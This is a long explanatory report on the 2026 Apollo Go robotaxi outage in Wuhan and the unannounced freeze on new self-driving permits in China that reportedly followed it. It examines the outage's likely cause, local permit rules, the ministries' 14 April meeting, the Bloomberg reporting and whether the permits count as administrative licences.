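# China's 2026 freeze on new robotaxi permits after the Apollo Go outage in Wuhan

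## What happened in Wuhan, and what permits does a robotaxi need in China?

In 2026 China reportedly paused new permits for self-driving cars nationwide. The pause followed an outage on the evening of 31 March, when about 100 driverless taxis belonging to the internet company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province in central China. On 14 April three ministries publicly ordered local authorities to carry out a safety review. On 29 April Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that the government had suspended new permits. In late July San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026) reported that permits were available again.

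A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself and carries paying or trial passengers, usually with nobody at the wheel. Baidu's service is called Apollo Go in English and Luobo Kuaipao in Chinese. It launched in 2021 and began operating in Wuhan in May 2022, according to Liu and Chen (2026), in *Wuhan police rescue passengers stranded in robotaxis*. Wuhan became its most developed market. The service area there grew to 3,000 square kilometres, and at peak each car averaged 20 rides a day, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). 王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*, estimates that a ten-kilometre ride cost 4 to 16 yuan, against 18 to 30 yuan in an ordinary taxi. In August 2025 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told investors that Apollo Go had reached break-even per vehicle in Wuhan. This means only that a car's fares covered its direct running costs, according to *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国*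 (2026), an article on the business site 虎嗅. Even so, when the outage happened, Wuhan was where a Chinese robotaxi business had come closest to making a profit.

### The evening of 31 March

Calls to 122, the traffic police emergency number, began at 8:57 pm. Callers reported Apollo Go cars blocking the road, and the authorities sent traffic and transport officers together with Apollo Go staff, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Early the next morning, the police said in a notice that their preliminary finding was a system failure. They said all passengers had left the cars safely, nobody was hurt, and the investigation would continue.

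About 100 stopped cars is a reasonable working figure, but it rests largely on one traffic officer's estimate. The police notice mentioned only "multiple" vehicles, and Liu and Chen wrote that afternoon that no official count of vehicles or passengers had been released. The usual figure of at least 100 comes from the officer's remark in a video from the Shanghai news outlet The Paper, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The news agency AP attributed "more than 100" to the police statement, but it probably combined the officer's remark with the notice. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a July commentary on the portal ifeng, gives a range of about 80 to 100. Information Age's *System malfunction leaves robotaxis stranded in traffic* (2026) reported "hundreds", which fits none of the other figures. An automatic digest on Caixin's page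 puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars in late 2024, so perhaps a tenth of it stopped, or less if the fleet had grown since.

The cars blocked lanes on main roads, including the Second and Third Ring Roads. How passengers fared depended largely on where their car stopped. A passenger named Lu Guanggu told the news site Jiemian that his car halted on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road and that a trip of about 20 minutes took nearly two hours (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). He said large trucks sped past on both sides, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. He gave that account at around 10:40 pm, while still in the car or just after leaving it, so his car must have stopped at about the time of the first calls to the police. Another passenger wrote on the social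 network Rednote of spending more than 90 minutes on an overpass among dump trucks.

The doors did open, according to the traffic officer in the video and passengers. GDN Online, a Bahraini news site that ran a longer version of the Reuters text, reported police as saying that passengers were able to get out safely. That is true of a car on a side street, but on a ring road at night some passengers did not want to step out into fast traffic, so they stayed in their seats and phoned the police.

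Accounts of the emergency buttons conflict. Lu called the in-car SOS system useless, and he had a video in which his calls to the number on the rear-seat screen cut off one after another. He eventually got through on an ordinary customer hotline. In August, 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) retold a very similar story, possibly Lu's own, of a passenger who pressed the button repeatedly and needed more than 20 phone calls to reach anyone. Another passenger told the newspaper Red Star News that the car had felt jerky from the start, turned a corner and stopped. The screen showed a message that the driving system had a fault and that staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the SOS button on the ceiling. An employee answered within about 10 to 15 seconds, blamed a network fault, offered a refund and suggested getting out. The reports don't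 show whether the car, the place or the time of the call made the difference. A few employees may have faced a hundred calls at once.

Some of the stopped cars also caused crashes. Wang mentions online videos of robotaxis that other vehicles had rear-ended, and the July ifeng commentary describes several rear-end collisions by drivers who could not brake in time. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) also reports collisions without injuries. No one has published a count of the collisions.

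Baidu did not immediately respond to Reuters on 1 April, and two days later *System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan* (Cheng, 2026) reported that Apollo Go had yet to make a formal public statement. Lu received two free rides and two 20-yuan vouchers, which he thought too little. Another passenger, who had been close to tears on a viaduct, got a half-price coupon. An Apollo Go representative told Jiemian that operations in Wuhan had resumed, but customer service told other outlets on 1 April that all robotaxis in the city had stopped taking orders. The customer service account proved correct. In June 王 described rows of Apollo Go cars under sunshades in an out-of-the-way car park. The app still listed Wuhan as an open city but answered every ride request with a message that no cars were free. Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan only in August. This Wuhan suspension, which affected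 one company's service in one city, is separate from the nationwide freeze on new permits, though the two overlapped for months and news reports do not always distinguish them.

### Why so many cars stopped at once

A taxi with nobody at the wheel needs Level 4 automation. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take the wheel on request. A Level 4 car drives without any human who could take over, but only within the conditions its makers designed it for, such as a mapped district in ordinary weather. If it cannot continue safely, it must therefore end the trip by itself with a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which may mean pulling over to the roadside or braking to a halt in its lane.

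The usual explanation of the Wuhan outage is that many cars performed a minimal-risk manoeuvre at the same time. The ifeng commentary from July gives the core of it, and with a little background the sequence runs as follows:

1. Every car has a data link to Baidu's cloud platform. Over this link staff in a control centre watch the fleet and give remote assistance, that is, help to a car in a situation that its own software cannot resolve.
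2. On 31 March many cars lost contact with the platform at about the same moment.
3. The software in each car treated the loss of contact as a reason to stop, and started a minimal-risk manoeuvre.
4. The manoeuvre ended in the lane and not at the roadside. Because the cars all depended on the same platform, roads across the city filled with stationary cars within minutes.

Most of the evidence for a communication failure comes from passengers. About half an hour after his car stopped, Lu heard a recorded message attributing the problem to a "network issue", and the employee who answered the SOS call in the milder account gave a similar explanation. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Jiemian that when many cars stop at once, a breakdown in communication with the back end is a more likely cause than the driving software. Lu also recalled that his car left the main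 carriageway only after the SOS system had responded. If he remembered this correctly, the car could still drive but had been missing a connection or an instruction from outside.

This remains an inference. One car's screen displayed a driving system fault, not a network fault. A faulty software update could also stop many cars at once, so the timing alone does not establish the cause. It is also unclear why only part of the fleet stopped. Some of the 1,000 or more cars were presumably parked or charging, but a complete platform failure should have stopped every Apollo Go car in service in Wuhan, and perhaps in other cities. The reports by Caixin, Reuters and AP mention only Wuhan, which would fit better with a fault in the city's own part of the network. The ifeng commentary attributes the outage to a broken link to the cloud, while the ifeng news item from August attributes it to a fault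 in the cloud system itself. These faults would need different repairs, but the Chinese press does not always distinguish between them.

An operator has reasons to want a Level 4 car to stop when it loses its data link to the control centre, even though the software needs no human help with the driving. Without the link, nobody can see what the car is doing, talk to the passengers or help the car past an obstacle. Stopping is the cautious choice for a single car on a quiet street, but a hundred cars stopping on ring roads at night are a hazard, and whatever broke the link may also have cut off the staff who would normally deal with stopped cars. Tech Brew concluded that central cloud systems leave robotaxis especially open to mass shutdowns, and that operators have no clear plan for one.

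Zhu's more specific criticism was that the cars should have been able to pull over. An industry analyst whom Jiemian did not name went further, arguing that a communication failure should never paralyse a fleet, so operators need backups in the cars, the platform and the links between them. A draft national safety standard from June is in line with these views, since it would allow remote assistance but forbid self-driving systems from relying on it to drive.

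Some people in the industry saw the stop as less of a failure. One told The Paper that the cars had probably met an unexpected situation and triggered a safety self-check, a deliberate safety feature, and compared the stop with what happened in San Francisco in December 2025. A power cut there had put out the traffic lights, and cars run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stood still at junctions across the city. Waymo explained, in Information Age's summary, that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but that the scale of the power cut left some of them stationary for too long. In both cities a single trigger stopped many cars at once. But other drivers in San Francisco could see that the lights were out, while in Wuhan, if the usual explanation is right, the trigger was inside Baidu's own system and the drivers coming up behind on the ring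 road had no warning.

Baidu or the authorities could settle much of this by publishing the cause of the outage, but neither appears to have done so. On 2 April an employee of Wuhan's transport bureau told reporters that the root cause was under investigation and that an official bulletin would give the results. By late July, when permits were becoming available again, neither Baidu nor any government body had published a cause. On 5 September FintecDaily wrote that Apollo Go had still not disclosed what triggered the fault or what it had changed since, and that the company had not answered questions another Chinese outlet sent on 26 August. 虎嗅 noticed that Baidu's third-quarter results, published on 16 November, left Wuhan out of their account of robotaxi progress. The best explanation available to the public is still the police notice of 1 April, which gave a preliminary finding of a system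 failure.

### National rules, local permits

A company that wants to run robotaxis in China applies city by city, under national rules. The Ministry of Public Security, the Ministry of Transport and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued these rules on 27 July 2021, under the English title Rules for Road Test and Demonstration Application of Intelligent Connected Vehicles (Trial). "Intelligent connected vehicle" is the Chinese regulatory term that covers self-driving cars. The rules took effect on 1 September 2021 and replaced the 2018 road-test rules, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Local authorities usually cite them by their file number, as document 97 of 2021.

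Document 97 has "trial" in its title, but its rules were still in use in May 2026. On 6 May, a week after Bloomberg reported the freeze, the city of Chongqing issued rules for tests on motorways, 重庆市经济和信息化委员会's *重庆市智能网联汽车高速公路测试管理细则（试行）* (2026), which again named document 97 among their legal bases.

Document 97 covers road testing and demonstration application. Road testing means trying out a car's self-driving function on designated stretches of public road, which can be city streets or expressways. Demonstration application means carrying people or goods on such roads as a pilot. The three ministries set this framework, and cities write their own detailed rules and decide on permit applications.

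The deciding body is usually a joint working group of the three ministries' local counterparts. In Suzhou, near Shanghai, the bureaus for industry, police and transport jointly issued 苏州市工业和信息化局's *苏州市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则（试行）* (2022) to carry out document 97. Chongqing's general rules, 重庆市经济和信息化委员会's *重庆市智能网联汽车道路测试与应用实施细则（试行）* (2022), add the city management bureau and the governments of districts that host pilot zones. Shenzhen's revised draft, 深圳市交通运输局's *深圳市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则（修订征求意见稿）*, lists the transport bureau first and adds the city's planning commission. It also provides for opening roads gradually, outwards from small areas, so a permit need not cover every street in the city.

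Xiamen's draft for consultation, 厦门市工信局's *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）* (2026), sets out which agency does what. The industry bureau coordinates and checks the vehicles' status in the MIIT's announcements. The transport bureau oversees commercial passenger and freight vehicles. The traffic police issue temporary number plates and handle accidents.

Many cities have added further stages above the two in document 97. Shanghai did so in a regulation of its own, 上海市人民政府's *上海市智能网联汽车测试与应用管理办法* (2021), and Nanjing has proposed it in a consultation draft, *南京市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用与商业化试点管理实施细则（试行）（征求意见稿）*. The names vary from place to place:

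| City | Stages of permission | Status of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Suzhou | Road testing, demonstration application | Issued June 2022 |
| Shenzhen | Road testing, demonstration application | Draft revision |
| Chongqing | Road testing, demonstration application, demonstration operation | Issued September 2022 |
| Xiamen | Road testing, demonstration application, demonstration operation | Draft, 2026 |
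| Shanghai | Road testing, demonstration application, demonstration operation, commercial operation | In force since February 2022 |
| Nanjing | Road testing, demonstration application, commercial pilot, commercial operation | Draft |

The general order is the same everywhere. A company first tests its cars, then carries people or goods on a trial basis, and later runs the service as a business. Under Nanjing's draft, a company may charge for rides during the commercial pilot, but must still keep to designated roads in a pilot area. Full commercial operation is for vehicles that have passed testing and meet the ordinary requirements for commercial transport.

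The stage is only part of what a company has to get approved. 虎嗅 lists four decisions by regulators that shape what a robotaxi business can earn in a city: permission to carry passengers with no staff in the car, the extent of the roads open to robotaxis, the right to charge fares, and approval for additional vehicles. This is also why it is hard to judge a company's business by its number of cities alone. Apollo Go was in 30 cities worldwide in October 2026, but in some of them it was only testing.

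Applicants must meet conditions too. 汕头市人民政府's *道路测试与示范应用主体、驾驶人及车辆相关要求*, an annex to the rules of Shantou, a city in Guangdong province, is a fair sample. The applicant must be a legal entity registered in China and able to pay compensation for injuries and damage. It must also be able to record, analyse and reconstruct incidents, protect both the cars and the remote monitoring platform against cyberattack, and monitor its vehicles remotely in real time. If Wuhan has a similar condition, then the ability to watch every car, which relied on the data link that apparently failed on 31 March, was part of what qualified Baidu for a permit. That would give an operator one more reason to make a car stop when the link goes down.

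### A test notice from Nanjing

Nanjing, the capital of Jiangsu province, has published a blank copy of its lowest-stage permit, 南京市工业和信息化局's two-page *智能网联汽车道路测试通知书*, or "road test notice". The front page has a statement that the city's joint working group has examined the application and approves tests on designated roads within Nanjing. The bureaus for industry, police and transport all sign the notice, which is valid for 18 months from the day of issue.

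Before a car can go on the road, the company also needs temporary number plates for trial vehicles. It applies for them to the traffic police, submitting the notice and the papers required by the vehicle registration rules.

The back of the form has six entries:

- the company that runs the tests
- the vehicles, each with its identification number or another unique code
- the first and last day of the tests, and the hours of each day
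- the stretches of road, each under the name that the authorities have published for it
- the test drivers, each with name and identity card number
- the test items, one by one

Suppose a company holds a notice, issued on 1 March 2026, for 50 cars on ten roads in Nanjing. It may run those cars on those roads during the listed hours and dates, until the end of August 2027 at the latest. If the company builds a fifty-first car, even an identical one, it can't get a plate from the police because the car's number is not on the notice. The working group must first approve a new or amended notice. The same applies to adding an eleventh road. To test in Suzhou, in the same province, the company has to apply to the Suzhou authorities under Suzhou's rules, because the Nanjing notice covers only roads inside Nanjing.

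A fleet like the one in Wuhan ran on permits for later stages, which may look different from Nanjing's test form. That form has a line for named test drivers, and a robotaxi with paying passengers usually has no test driver. But 虎嗅 lists approval of additional vehicles among the ordinary constraints on a robotaxi business in any city, so companies also need approval to add cars outside Nanjing and after the testing stage.

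Under a system like this, officials can halt the industry's growth by withholding new approvals, without removing cars already on the road. Gioino (2026), in *萝卜快跑”大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放*, summarised Bloomberg's report as saying that companies could no longer enlarge their fleets, start new test projects or move into more cities. On the Nanjing model, each of these steps needs a fresh approval. A long enough pause could also affect existing cars, because a company whose 18-month notice expired during the freeze would depend on officials not treating its renewal as a new permit.

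## Who ordered the freeze, and what did it cover?

The three ministries ordered the review, and the departments that acted for them are publicly known, but nobody has published an order for the freeze. Almost everything known about the freeze in its first weeks comes from one Bloomberg article, which cites unnamed sources on what it covered but does not identify who ordered it.

### The meeting of 14 April

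On 14 April, two weeks after the outage, three departments took part in a joint meeting on road testing and demonstration application: MIIT's Equipment Industry Department I, the Ministry of Public Security's Traffic Management Bureau and the Ministry of Transport's Transport Services Department. They are the national counterparts of the industry, police and transport bureaus that sign a test notice in a city such as Nanjing. Internet Info Agency (2026), a Chinese car-news service, published the fullest English account of the meeting.

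The meeting instructed local authorities to:

- carry out a comprehensive self-inspection in light of recent safety incidents
- identify and analyse the main problems
- correct what they found
- set up and improve working mechanisms
- refine their management policies
- tighten safety supervision throughout the testing process
- strengthen their ability to respond to emergencies

The departments also promised to keep improving the rules for autonomous driving, add emergency support, and set up a system for assessing the technology's maturity and safety at the national, local and company levels.

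Chinese state media published a shorter account in English, without the three-level assessment. Xinhua's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) has the same text as the article by CGTN, the state broadcaster's international arm. The People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2026) repeats this text and credits the central government's English website, so the three pages are effectively one source.

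Neither account names Baidu or Wuhan. The state media text refers only to "recent safety events". The link to Apollo Go came from Reuters, where *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (Wang and Woo, 2026) reported a statement by MIIT that day and added that the meeting followed the outage. The plural "events" may be only a translator's choice, since Chinese nouns usually do not show number, so it is weak evidence that officials had several failures in mind. Given the date and the subject, there isn't much doubt that the outage prompted the meeting.

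None of these texts mentions permits or tells cities to stop, slow or limit approvals. Their stated aim is for testing and demonstration to proceed safely and in good order, which is hard to reconcile with a halt. Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026), an entry in a database of technology regulation, classifies the measures as a testing requirement "under deliberation" and records no suspension of permits. It treats companies as the target, but in the published accounts the instructions went to local authorities, who would then have to deal with the companies.

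Still, officials may say more at a meeting than they publish afterwards. In April 2025 MIIT held a meeting on driver-assistance technology and published a statement telling carmakers to be clearer about what the technology could do. The Star's *China is reining in smart driving tech weeks after fatal crash* (2025) cited one unnamed person familiar with the discussions, who said officials had gone further, for example by setting rules against describing such features as "self-driving". The departments could likewise have told cities at the 14 April meeting to hold back permits and left this out of the published account. It is therefore plausible that the freeze began at that meeting, but the 2025 case isn't evidence that it did.

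### Bloomberg's report of 29 April

Fifteen days after the meeting, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles, citing anonymous sources familiar with the matter. They said the suspension prevented companies from adding robotaxis to their fleets, starting new test projects or entering new cities. They could not say how long it would last. They also said that Apollo Go's service in Wuhan had stopped while local authorities investigated the outage.

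The same people said that at the April meeting the three agencies had called for a full self-review and closer safety monitoring, which matches the published account. They added that the local officials at the meeting came from cities with robotaxis or other autonomous-driving pilots. The match is only slight evidence that the sources are reliable, since the instructions had been public for two weeks.

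Bloomberg did not report which body ordered the suspension, and attributed it only to "China" in the article's opening sentence. It described the meeting immediately after that sentence, but did not make clear whether the three agencies announced the suspension there. It also gave no start date for the suspension and mentioned no written order.

According to Bloomberg, this was at least the second time regulators had paused new permits because of an incident related to Baidu. In 2024 residents of Wuhan protested against Apollo Go's robotaxis because they feared taxi drivers would lose their jobs. Late that year regulators froze approvals for several months to calm the public, then resumed them in early 2025. Bloomberg did not name the responsible agency in that case either.

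Reuters relayed the story the same day in *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), but could not immediately verify it. The three ministries did not answer either news agency's faxed questions before publication, and Baidu did not respond.

Pony AI, a competitor of Baidu, told Reuters that its robotaxis in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen were running normally and that preparations in Changsha and Hangzhou were going to plan. WeRide, another competitor, said that its Chinese services, which covered more than 1,000 square kilometres, were also running normally, and that it supported the authorities' efforts to ensure high safety standards across the industry.

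Neither company confirmed or denied the freeze. Both spoke mainly about existing services, which a freeze on new permits would not affect. Pony AI's remark about Changsha and Hangzhou does not necessarily contradict Bloomberg's report that companies could not enter new cities. A company can hire staff and rent depots before it has a permit, and Pony AI did not specify which permits it already held in those two cities.

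Baidu's shares fell by as much as 3.9% in Hong Kong on the day of the report, and Pony AI and WeRide each lost about 2%.

### Many articles, one source

The story spread quickly, often without Bloomberg's caveats. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported the suspension as fact the same day and gave the same 3.9% fall in Baidu's shares. S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* opens with a sentence almost identical to Bloomberg's. Fortune (2026) credited Bloomberg on 4 May but wrote that Beijing had suspended all new autonomous driving permits, whereas Bloomberg had specified Level 4.

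Some writers changed Bloomberg's story. Wheelfront, a motoring website, credited Bloomberg but made the ban on new robotaxis and new cities part of the message that the three agencies delivered at the April meeting. Smy, in *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage*, also credited Bloomberg but wrote that operators could not expand until the authorities had fully analysed the outage, a condition Bloomberg's sources had not given. Smy also wrote that China had suspended Apollo Go as an operator, whereas Bloomberg had reported a halt only to its service in Wuhan. All these articles repeat Bloomberg's report, so they do not independently confirm the freeze.

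*Chinese authorities impose a cooling-off period for robotaxis* (Ro, 2026), published by the car site ArenaEV on 29 May, may be an exception. Ro wrote that the three ministries made the decision and that it covered only new vehicles "for passenger use", and expected it to last until the end of June. Bloomberg's article has none of these details, so Ro may have had another source. But Ro didn't name one, and the end date proved too early, since reports that permits were available again came only in late July. The article is therefore weak evidence that the ministries ordered the freeze.

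The business outlet Caixin, which had covered the outage, does not appear to have confirmed the freeze with its own sources. The closest thing to confirmation from a company comes from Han Xu, WeRide's chief executive, who, according to Ro, suggested that regulators reward companies with solid safety records and penalise only those with poor ones. Han would probably not have asked for this if nothing was holding WeRide back, although the burden of the review alone may have prompted the remark.

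MIIT has had opportunities to clear the matter up. Guo Shougang heads MIIT's Equipment Industry Department I, which helped to convene the April meeting. On 27 July he told journalists that authorities across China had so far issued more than 20,000 permits for testing and demonstration and opened over 57,000 kilometres of road, according to 陈 (2026), in *工信部：全国累计发放智能网联汽车测试示范牌照超2万张*. Bloomberg had reported three days earlier that some cities were issuing permits again, but the article includes no comment from Guo on either a stop or a restart. Without figures from before and after the outage, his total cannot show whether the number of permits stopped growing in the spring.

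Guo spoke again at an MIIT press conference on 11 September, promising to develop safety standards, expand pilots cautiously and strengthen supervision (崔, 2026, *工信部：稳妥推进智能网联汽车生产准入和上路通行试点*). That report includes no comment from him on a freeze either.

Even so, the freeze probably happened. Bloomberg's account was specific, and Pony AI and WeRide both answered questions that day without denying it, though their falling share prices gave them a strong reason to deny a false report. The ministries' silence is weaker evidence, since they might have ignored faxed questions whether or not the story was true.

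### What stopped and what did not

The evidence is uneven from one activity to another:

| Activity | Did the freeze cover it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Adding robotaxis to an existing fleet | Yes | Bloomberg's sources |
| Starting a new test project | Yes | Bloomberg's sources |
| Taking an existing service to another city | Yes | Bloomberg's sources |
| A new company's first permit | Almost certainly | A newcomer needs a new test project |
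| Running cars that already had permits | No, though Apollo Go had stopped in Wuhan | Statements by Pony AI and WeRide |
| Renewing a permit about to expire | Unknown | Bloomberg did not address it |
| Driverless delivery vans and lorries | Unclear | Bloomberg's wording allows either reading |
| Level 3 cars | Apparently not | Bloomberg limited the freeze to Level 4 |

The carmaker XPeng, a newcomer, was preparing a robotaxi service during these months. Its chairman, He Xiaopeng, took the first ride in an internal trial on 9 July, while the freeze was reportedly still in force, according to *萝卜快跑“趴窝”三个月后，小鹏、吉利为何加速入场？* (新闻眼, 2026), a self-published column on the portal Sina. The trial may have been compatible with the freeze, because XPeng had reached regular road testing in January and may have relied on permits from before the outage. An internal trial is also some way from a public service.

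The freeze seems to have covered every stage of permission, from the permit a new test project needs to the later approval a company needs to enlarge a commercial fleet. In 2025 Shanghai issued permits of various kinds to 932 vehicles from 41 companies, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai strengthens intelligent connected vehicle development* (2026). Of these, 192 vehicles from 13 companies got permits for demonstration operation. At the total rate of 932 vehicles a year, three months without new permits would hold up about 230 vehicles in Shanghai alone. The actual number would be smaller if some of those vehicles were below Level 4.

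Bloomberg reported that China had suspended new permits, and listed no cities or exceptions. Local officials grant the permits, so a national freeze could work only if every city with a permit scheme stopped granting them, and no city appears to have announced that it had. Chongqing's motorway rules of 6 May cover tests of cars at Level 3 and above, which includes Level 4, so the city was still preparing for such tests. But it could have issued the rules without granting any permits under them.

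The least clear part of the freeze's scope is whether it included driverless vans and lorries, because there is direct evidence only for robotaxis. The review dealt with demonstration application in general, which includes carrying goods, so it would have covered goods vehicles. Bloomberg's phrase "level four autonomous driving vehicles" is just as broad, since a driverless lorry can be Level 4. But Bloomberg's sources mentioned only robotaxis, and Ro's version covers only passenger vehicles. Cities held up lorries if they stopped signing all Level 4 permits, but they could have kept approving them if their instructions concerned only robotaxis.

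### Who could have given the order

The three ministries are the most likely to have ordered the freeze. They manage the national framework together, and they had just met officials from the cities whose permits were at stake. A nationwide pause also suggests that the order came from the central government.

But the instruction could have come from higher up, for example from the State Council, China's cabinet, with the ministries only passing it on. There may also have been no single order. City officials who had to inspect their own schemes and correct the faults had an obvious reason not to sign new permits until they had finished. For a company waiting for a permit, the effect would have been much like a freeze. Bloomberg's sources spoke of a suspension, which makes a deliberate decision more likely, but their published account doesn't describe how the order was given.

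The division of work between the central government and the cities makes it even harder to tell who ordered the freeze. Local officials would have been the ones withholding permits, whatever legal standing an instruction from the central government had.

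## What legal form did the freeze take?

The freeze was probably never set out in a published legal document. No decree, notice or numbered circular imposing it appears to be available from the three ministries or the cities that issue permits. Most likely, the ministries told city officials to hold back permits, and the cities then stopped approving applications without announcing it. This is an inference from how the permits work and what officials published in the same months.

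### The search for a written order

The closest thing to an official document is still Internet Info Agency's account of the 14 April meeting, which does not mention permits. Digital Policy Alert classifies the announcement as an "order", but its timeline lists no later event.

The freeze also ended without a public order. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's July report, again relied on unnamed sources, and MIIT did not answer faxed questions. One of the first new permits went to Momenta, a developer of self-driving software, which itself announced that it could test robotaxis in Shenzhen, according to Internet Info Agency's *Momenta Robotaxi Secures Shenzhen Road Testing Permit* (2026).

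Meanwhile, cities kept publishing other rules for self-driving cars. Chongqing's motorway rules of 6 May have a document number and a line marking them for public release. On 25 May Shenzhen passed a revision of its regulation on intelligent connected vehicles, to take effect on 1 July, according to Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026). If the authorities had suspended permits by a formal public decision, that decision would probably be as easy to find as these texts.

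The lack of a public document is strong evidence against a published order but only weak evidence against an internal circular. Chinese ministries can send instructions to local departments without posting them online, and Article 16 of the national Regulations on Open Government Information lets agencies withhold internal information and records of their deliberations.

### Four possible forms

The freeze is least likely to have taken the form of a published administrative decision. Such a decision would have had an issuing body, a date and a text that companies could quote to investors. Pony AI and WeRide quoted no such text when reporters asked them about the freeze in April.

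An unpublished circular would explain how officials in many cities could stop issuing new permits at about the same time, since they would all have had the same wording. But Bloomberg did not mention a document in its April or July report. Reporters usually say when they have seen an order or a source has described one, so the omission is some evidence against a circular, though a source might have left it out to avoid being identified.

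An oral instruction fits the timing better. If Bloomberg's account of who attended the April meeting is right, the ministries could have told everyone who handles permits at once. Bloomberg's July report also dates the suspension to April, so it began in the four weeks between the outage and the first report. The meeting fell in the middle of that period. This does not prove that anyone at the meeting spoke about permits.

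The remaining possibility is that cities held applications back on their own during the review, which would have been easy. Under Beijing's 2020 test rules, *北京市自动驾驶车辆道路测试管理实施细则（试行）*, a joint working group meets periodically and confirms applications in the minutes (Article 4). A city with this procedure can pause permits without anyone signing a refusal, by leaving applications off the agenda.

The freeze also shows signs of national coordination, which local caution alone wouldn't explain. Bloomberg's sources described one national suspension and said that permits returned only after an industry-wide review ended in late June. But they also said that permits were returning gradually and only in some cities, which suggests that each city decided when to resume issuing them.

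The ministries may have given an oral instruction, which cities carried out by quietly stopping approvals. This would explain both observations. The instruction may have been no more precise than "finish your corrections before you approve anything new", which would have left each city to decide what counted as new and when its corrections were finished.

Shenzhen's draft rules require the city's working group to report to the three ministries on testing and demonstration every June and December (Article 31). If other cities have the same duty, the ministries could have used the June reports to check whether any city had ignored the freeze.

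Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) found that Pony AI and WeRide had added hundreds of cars during the year, which leaves some doubt about how strict the instruction was. Some of those cars may have been approved before the outage, so the growth doesn't show that cities ignored an order.

### Informal instruction in China

An unwritten instruction from a regulator is often called window guidance. The term comes from Japan, where the central bank used to tell commercial banks how much it wanted them to lend, and China's central bank adopted the practice. Officials say what they want at a meeting or by telephone, and the banks generally comply without a formal order because they depend on the same officials for later decisions.

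Strictly speaking, window guidance goes from a regulator to a company. An instruction from the three ministries to city officials would stay within the government, though it would affect a company waiting for a permit in much the same way. City officials also have reason to comply, because an official who approves 50 more cars against the ministries' wishes will have to answer for it if those cars block a ring road.

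China's video games industry went through a similar stop in 2021 and 2022. A developer needs approval from the National Press and Publication Administration before it can sell a game in China, and the agency normally published lists of approved games. The lists stopped after July 2021. No public order announced a halt, and the agency gave no end date, though in August 2021 it did publish a formal notice limiting the hours that children could play online. Approvals resumed in April 2022 with a new list of 45 games.

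China's freeze on video game approvals shows that a regulator can withhold approvals from an entire industry for months without publishing an order, while still issuing formal rules on related matters. A single national agency approved games and could stop on its own, but a robotaxi freeze needed many cities to act together. Some written or oral instruction from the central government is therefore more likely in the robotaxi case.

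### Are the permits licences in law?

If a robotaxi permit is an "administrative licence" under China's Administrative Licensing Law, in force since 2004, officials must decide on applications by set deadlines and give reasons for any refusal.

Article 2 defines a licence as an authority's permission to carry out a particular activity, given after the authority examines an application. A robotaxi permit fits this definition well, and the Nanjing test notice uses the word "approves".

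The permit may not count as a licence because of who created it. Articles 14 to 17 of the Administrative Licensing Law limit the power to create licences mainly to national laws, State Council regulations and decisions, and local regulations. A provincial-level government can create a temporary licence by its own rule, but only for one year. An ordinary ministry document can't create a licence, and document 97, the national rules of 2021, looks like an ordinary ministry document.

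Under the consultation draft, *智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理规范（试行）（征求意见稿）*, local authorities examined applications and issued notices to applicants that passed (Articles 12 and 20), and the attached form said that the authorities "approved" the tests. Under Shenzhen's draft rules, which carry out the final version, the company instead submits a "safety self-declaration", which the city's working group confirms (Articles 17 and 18). The drafters may have changed the wording to avoid creating a licence without the power to do so. The change makes little practical difference, because a company without a confirmed declaration still can't get plates for its cars.

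The argument for calling the permit a licence is stronger in some cities than in others:

- Shenzhen has a local regulation, which its legislature adopted in June 2022 and which covers road tests and demonstration applications, according to Shenzhen Justice Bureau's *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on the Administration of Intelligent Connected* (2024). A local regulation can create a licence.
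- Shanghai relies on a rule of the city government that took effect in February 2022. The one-year limit on temporary licences had long expired by the time of the freeze.
- Everywhere, the police issue the temporary number plates, and Article 8 of the national Road Traffic Safety Law requires such plates for unregistered cars. The plate therefore has a firmer legal basis than the permit behind it.

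If the permits are licences, an authority normally has 20 working days to decide, and its head can extend this by 10 (Article 42). If several departments handle an application jointly, the limit is 45 working days, with a possible extension of 15. Time spent on tests and expert reviews doesn't count towards these limits (Article 45). An authority that refuses an application must do so in writing, give reasons and tell the applicant how to challenge the decision (Article 38). It also can't base a refusal on unpublished provisions (Article 5), so a secret circular would be a poor defence.

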